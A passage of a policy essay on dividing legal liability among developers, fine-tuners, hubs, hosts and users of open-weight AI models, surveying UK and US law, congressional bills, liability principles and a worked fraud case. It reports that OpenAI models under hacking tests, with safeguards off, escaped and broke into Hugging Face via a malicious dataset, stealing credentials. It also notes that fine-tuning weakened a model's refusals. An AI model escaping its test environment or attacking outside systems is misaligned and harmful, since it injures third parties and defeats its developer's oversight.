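Britain has also targeted the tools through its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill set out an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to create child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. Its definition of a generator includes information in electronic form, so it avoids the EU's difficulty over whether a file of weights is a system. Because the definition depends on what someone made or adapted the tool for, a general image model wouldn't normally qualify, but an adapter trained to create this material would, including any copy on a user's computer.

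The UK has applied a similar rule to hacking tools for years. Its Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data for use in computer crime, or to supply it believing that such use is likely. An uploader who advertises a model for attacking other people's systems clearly risks prosecution under this law. Someone who publishes a general-purpose model without refusals could point to legitimate uses, and prosecutors would have to prove what the uploader intended or believed.

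American courts are similarly reluctant to treat a general supplier as an accomplice. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim that gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales, holding that knowing some dealers broke the law wasn't enough. A hub that hosts model weights and knows some downloaders will commit crimes is probably not an accomplice either, unless it does something to help them commit those crimes.

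Criminal law works best against people whom the police can identify. San Francisco's city attorney also had trouble identifying those responsible in a 2024 civil suit against the operators of 16 nudification websites, several of them based abroad. The complaint described how people had adapted open-source image models to make fake nude images, but it did not name the models' original developers as defendants.

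### What would the bills in Congress change?

In 2026, members of Congress proposed several ways to make AI companies more accountable, mostly in response to attacks by the companies' own agents. Some of the proposals would compensate victims, while others would only let the government supervise developers. Most leave unclear how they would apply to fine-tuners.

According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, several senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, so that companies have more reason to prevent harm such as attacks by rogue agents. "Makers and users" would cover A and F, but it could leave out hub D and inference host E. It would cover B only if fine-tuning a model counts as making one.

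Separately, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated a "duty of care". The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable steps. That resembles supervision more than the duty in a negligence claim, and it wouldn't by itself let a victim sue. The negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

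The FRONTIER Act also deals mainly with oversight. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules on frontier model development for three years but left state product liability law alone, as American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explained. Victims would therefore have kept their existing claims, but also the problems of proving causation. Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

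Trahan's other proposal, the CLAIM Act, is closer to what F's father would need. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis's earlier proposal, the RISE Act, would instead limit developers' liability if they disclosed enough about their models to the professionals who use them, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. A doctor can make some use of such disclosures, but F is not a professional and may never have opened A's page.

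The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would add strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for frontier developers. It would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's losses. Without that rule, a developer that releases open weights could use its licence to make a small downstream company pay for an injury.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing harm to third parties. The outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and it lets states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a later discussion draft would make developers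 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though most of the bill's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

Some critics say the draft would also make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune later. That depends on what "their models" and "unintended" mean. If a version fine-tuned by B still counts as developer A's model, A could be liable for a fault that B introduced and A had no chance to test. If only the developer's intentions matter, A might even be liable for an attack that a criminal planned, because A never intended it. A narrower reading would cover damage that nobody asked an agent to cause and leave deliberate attacks to criminal law.

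Slater complained in September that AI proposals too often assume a single company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors could avoid that mistake by stating who is liable after a modification. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, attempts this. It would make a business liable as a developer if it substantially modified an AI product before using it. Such a rule would give the father a claim against B in America much like his claim in the EU, but he would still have to find a company with enough money to pay.

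## On what principle should the duties be divided?

The bills in Congress treat modified models differently partly because people disagree about what makes someone responsible for them. Some think a party should answer for whatever it controls. Others would hold responsible the developer who chose to release the weights, the people who put the model to use, or whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. There is also a case for funding safety work jointly. Each view would produce a different law, and companies tend to prefer the one that costs them least.

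### Responsibility follows control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, defends this view in *Responsibility follows control*, an essay from July 2026. If someone uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, the project isn't to blame, because the site's owner decides what goes on it. But when somebody privately reports a security flaw, the Drupal team controls the repair and the timing of the announcement, so it has to give site owners a fair chance to protect themselves.

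Buytaert would divide duties for AI models in the same way. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, hubs for showing where a file came from and whether it is intact, product builders for what the model may do without human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. Road safety duties are already divided this way. Carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for the crash.

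Slater gives an example of lawmakers ignoring control. A 2025 California law requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to apps. That is feasible for Windows, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, some of which have no central accounts. After complaints, legislators revised the rules to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it.

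The revision also shows a weakness of the principle. The exemption depends on the licence, so a rich company could qualify by changing it. A similar rule for AI models would let a developer avoid its duties by giving up control. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, lists legal and regulatory advantages among developers' strategic reasons for openness. Atkinson, a former lawyer at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which releases open models, would exempt only non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

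Defenders of the principle can reply that the developer controls the decision to give control away. Someone who sells a car isn't responsible for the next owner's driving, but is responsible for hiding that the brakes don't work. This is a good reply, though it places a heavy burden on developers. A company that expects others to remove its model's refusals within days would have to justify the release as if the model had none.

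Buytaert makes an exception for a model that would greatly help people to cause catastrophic harm, because nobody may be able to control it effectively once it is public. He would let a government block the release if it had clear evidence both that the model would make such harm much easier than existing tools do and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. By "catastrophic" he means mass casualties or something comparable, so fraud and ordinary abuse wouldn't count. As of July, he had seen no public evidence that any open model had reached that threshold.

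### The last decision one party can make for everyone

Özcan and colleagues would shift the burden of proof to developers. Under their tiered approach, a developer would release the weights of an advanced model only with credible evidence that the risks could be managed, and would otherwise restrict access.

If 1,000 people download a model and each independently has a 99.9% chance of using it responsibly, the chance that all of them do is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 10,000 downloads, it is less than 0.01%. One careful company can prevent misuse before release, but afterwards prevention depends on everyone with a copy using it responsibly.

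A developer can't supervise the thousands of strangers who use its model once the weights are public. If it must answer for everything they do, its only safe course is not to release the weights. In 2024 Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face warned that SB 1047, a California bill on the largest models that the governor later vetoed, could seriously harm open-source AI. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California's and Colorado's AI Legislation* predicted that such rules would discourage sharing and favour closed models. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI accepted that this might happen but weighed it against the risks of releasing dangerous models.

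Countries without their own advanced models would lose the most from restrictions on open models. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. A hospital elsewhere may have to choose between running a small open model and sending patients' data abroad. Gomes also expects restrictions to push people towards informal channels and foreign providers with less oversight. His evidence for this is indirect and includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but the restrictions may still have some effect.

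Supporters of developer responsibility can answer much of the objection by limiting the heaviest duties to the most capable models. A company can test such a model with its safeguards removed and keep the weights private if the result is bad. This duty doesn't require the company to supervise anybody. It would still stop some open releases, but only those that failed the test. Hobbyists and universities could keep publishing nearly everything they publish now.

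### Does safety depend on how people use the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate focuses too much on the model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may mention only an urgent deadline, and the model never sees the harmful website behind the link. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, its developer would therefore have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

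They would therefore put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, where attackers use a model's output. They would also require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some limits to their argument. They think a model should refuse to make images of child sexual abuse, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also set aside cases where people rely on bad medical advice, and think studying the model makes sense there. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This seems right, because filtering the training data, for example, protects people even when nobody monitors the model's use.

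Duties on deployment do little against a user who can't be found, such as someone running a model at home under a false name. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an email scanner blocks a scam no matter who wrote it. But they admit that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers morally ought to bear some of that burden, but know of no legal tool to make them do so.

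Some victims have no scanner to protect them. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay draws on a framework for measuring how much a release adds to existing risk. By that measure, open models added substantially to the risk of sexual images made without consent but little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws. GLM-5.3's results make the 2024 judgement about software flaws look out of date.

Putting duties only on downstream companies can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model with one general developer and three specialists who fine-tune its work. When a regulator imposed a weak safety standard on the specialists alone, two of the three final products were less safe than with no regulation. A likely reason is that the developer can do less when it knows the specialists must make up the difference. Regulating both levels avoided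 the problem in the model. Nobody has measured this effect in real companies, but the result is a reason to keep some duties on the developer even when downstream companies have their own.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the standard economic approach, which comes from Steven Shavell's work on accident law. Under this approach, liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can each reduce it, exempting one from liability encourages that party to do too little.

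The answer can depend on how many models you count. Suppose a good set of safety tests costs A €100,000 to write, while a fine-tuner can write a rough set for €500. For B's model alone, it is cheaper for B to write the tests. But if 1,000 companies fine-tune A's model, they would spend a total of €500,000, five times what A would. Only B, however, can cheaply run the tests on its own version before publishing it. The cheapest arrangement is for A to write the tests and B to run them, so each should be liable for its own part.

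*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates an advantage of liability over a ban with a railway whose trains start fires. If the railway has to pay for the damage, it can keep running as long as it creates more value than the fires destroy, and it has a reason to shut down if it creates less. In principle, a developer who had to pay for damage from misuse could make the same calculation before releasing a model.

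Under negligence law, though, a careful developer pays nothing, even if releasing the weights was a bad idea. According to another article from the Institute for Law & AI, courts would probably ask AI companies only narrow questions about established safety practices, just as after a car crash they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether driving a heavy SUV was worth the extra danger to others. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm without proof of carelessness, so the company would also have to consider whether to release the model at all.

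Strict liability gained support after the break-ins by developers' own agents. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, compares it to the rule that a tiger's keeper must pay for injuries however good the cage was. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, with the host and the user each potentially liable for the whole loss. A victim who couldn't find the user could then collect everything from the host. By contrast, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes Colorado's 2026 law, which divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases according to how much each was to blame. When a court divides fault, the victim may never receive the share owed by a party that has disappeared.

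American courts may not adopt strict liability on their own. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thought they were unlikely to do so if judges see AI as socially useful. He thought negligence law could still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Open release is vulnerable because it brings in no access fees. In the mathematical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the original provider liable for downstream accidents leaves everyone's investment and profits unchanged under certain conditions, because the provider recovers the cost by raising those fees. A developer that gives its weights away can't do this, so it would have to absorb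 the cost, buy insurance or stop releasing them.

Supporters can reply that liability is supposed to work this way, and that a company that can't pay for the damage a release will do perhaps shouldn't release the model. But unlike the railway, which can charge its passengers, the developer of a free model receives very little of the value the model creates for other people. It might therefore withhold a model whose benefits far exceed its harms. Strict liability makes more sense for a narrow class of dangerous models than for open models in general, and public support for useful releases could offset some of the loss.

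### Paying for safety together

A pooled system would spread the work and the cost. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers some theoretical support. It simulates losses that spread from firm to firm and compares two rules. Under the first, each firm pays only for the loss it directly causes to the next. Under the second, every firm always pays a fixed share. The shared rule worked like insurance, and every firm did better on a measure that penalises large bills. Well-connected distribution centres paid more. By analogy, a hub such as Hugging Face would carry a large share.

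Gomes wants an international institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would rely partly on chips that can prove what they are running. These chips could extend oversight to private copies that no hub or host can see, but older chips lack the feature, and many people would reasonably object to a home computer that reports on its owner. It would be easier to start with shared testing and incident reporting.

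If every developer pays the same amount into the pool whatever it releases, none of them saves money by being careful. The institution could charge developers more if their models do badly in its tests, as insurers do with bad drivers. It would also need a steadier income than IFTAS had when it scanned images for federated networks.

It also matters who runs the institution. After the Hugging Face break-in, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 members, The Next Web reported. Anthropic was not among them. An industry alliance can share tools quickly, but this one shouldn't also decide whether a release is safe, because Nvidia, its leading member, sells the chips that run these models and has agreed to buy their largest hub.

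### What happened at Hugging Face in July 2026

Both sides of the debate could cite that break-in. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, the company's staff first sent the recorded commands to leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

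The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The stolen credentials never left the company's systems. Clem Delangue, the chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models allowed this work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blamed the guardrails for harming defence, but Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

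OpenAI (2026) announced five days after the disclosure that the attackers were its own escaped models. The company had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and the models were looking for the answers to the test. The attack therefore came from closed models whose developer controlled their weights and safeguards, which is evidence against the view that keeping weights private is enough.

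However, control did help after the attack. OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt the unreleased model involved, which nobody could have done with a public download. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. With that access before the attack, Hugging Face might have been able to rely on a closed model, though it would have had to send sensitive data to an outside company.

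### The companies' interests

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026) on 24 July. The signatories asked Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models, arguing that these models help defenders, strengthen competition and let more people look for faults. They conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They asked for public investment in computing and shared evaluation tools, but didn't propose who should carry out safety duties after a release.

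Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed. Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models and that they stood to benefit from the scrutiny. OpenAI and Google then signed the letter, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

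In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied ever advocating a ban. He proposed tighter controls on chips for China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it could take years.

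Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, action against distillation adds nothing to safety and mainly hurts cheaper competitors. This is a fair point about misuse, but Amodei defended such action mostly as a way to slow authoritarian governments. Masnick also feared that compulsory testing would become a formality that only large companies could afford. That concern is less serious if the rule covers only the most capable models, since their developers already spend heavily on training.

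The companies that sell closed models and those that profit from open ones both have a stake in the test results. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it does mean an outside body should run the tests.

### Can export controls reach an open model?

Governments can also act at chokepoints, the few places everyone must pass through. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work there, but not after a developer has published the weights.

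He begins with a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The order was clumsy, but it took effect because Anthropic still controlled all access to the models.

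Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment apply before anyone trains a model. According to one article in Just Security, they can cause meaningful delays but are unlikely to contain a technology that spreads through open releases. According to another, controls on open models themselves would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access and do little about misuse at home. Export controls can therefore influence who trains future powerful models, but they don't help A, B or D decide what to do about a model that has already been released.

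### One fraud under five principles

Suppose F is a swindler who runs C's compressed copy of B's medical model at home and asks it to write letters from an invented pharmacist offering a fake heart medicine. A's original model would refuse, but B's version complies because medical training weakened its refusals and B never retested it. Several patients pay, and one stops taking the real medicine and becomes seriously ill.

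| Principle | What A owes | What B owes | If nobody finds F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An honest account of its tests and of the known risk from fine-tuning | An answer for publishing without a retest | Patients can claim from B for its own failure, but not for F's choice |
| Release | Most of the responsibility, because it could foresee such changes | A smaller share | A pays |
| Deployment | Little | Little, unless it also runs the model for customers | Patients depend on email filters, banks and real pharmacists |
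| Cheapest prevention | Tests that fine-tuners can use | Running them | Whoever skipped its part pays; under strict liability, A or B may pay even if it was careful |
| Pooling | A large contribution | A small contribution and a report of the fault | A common fund could compensate the patients |

The choice of principle matters most for A. Under the control principle, A has done its part if it tested the model and warned fine-tuners. Under the release principle, a warning isn't enough, because A knew that some of them would ignore it. The case against B is strongest if responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm with little effort, because a basic retest would probably have revealed the problem.

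Small changes to the facts would shift responsibility considerably. If F had used host E, E's filter might have blocked the request and its logs could have helped the police, so E would have duties under every principle. If B had removed the refusals on purpose and advertised the result to swindlers, B would deserve much of the blame on almost any view.

F might also have asked for a friendly letter from a pharmacy about a new heart medicine, without mentioning that the pharmacy and the medicine didn't exist. A's original model would probably have written it, as it would for an honest pharmacist. In that case, neither A's refusals nor B's retest would have made a difference.
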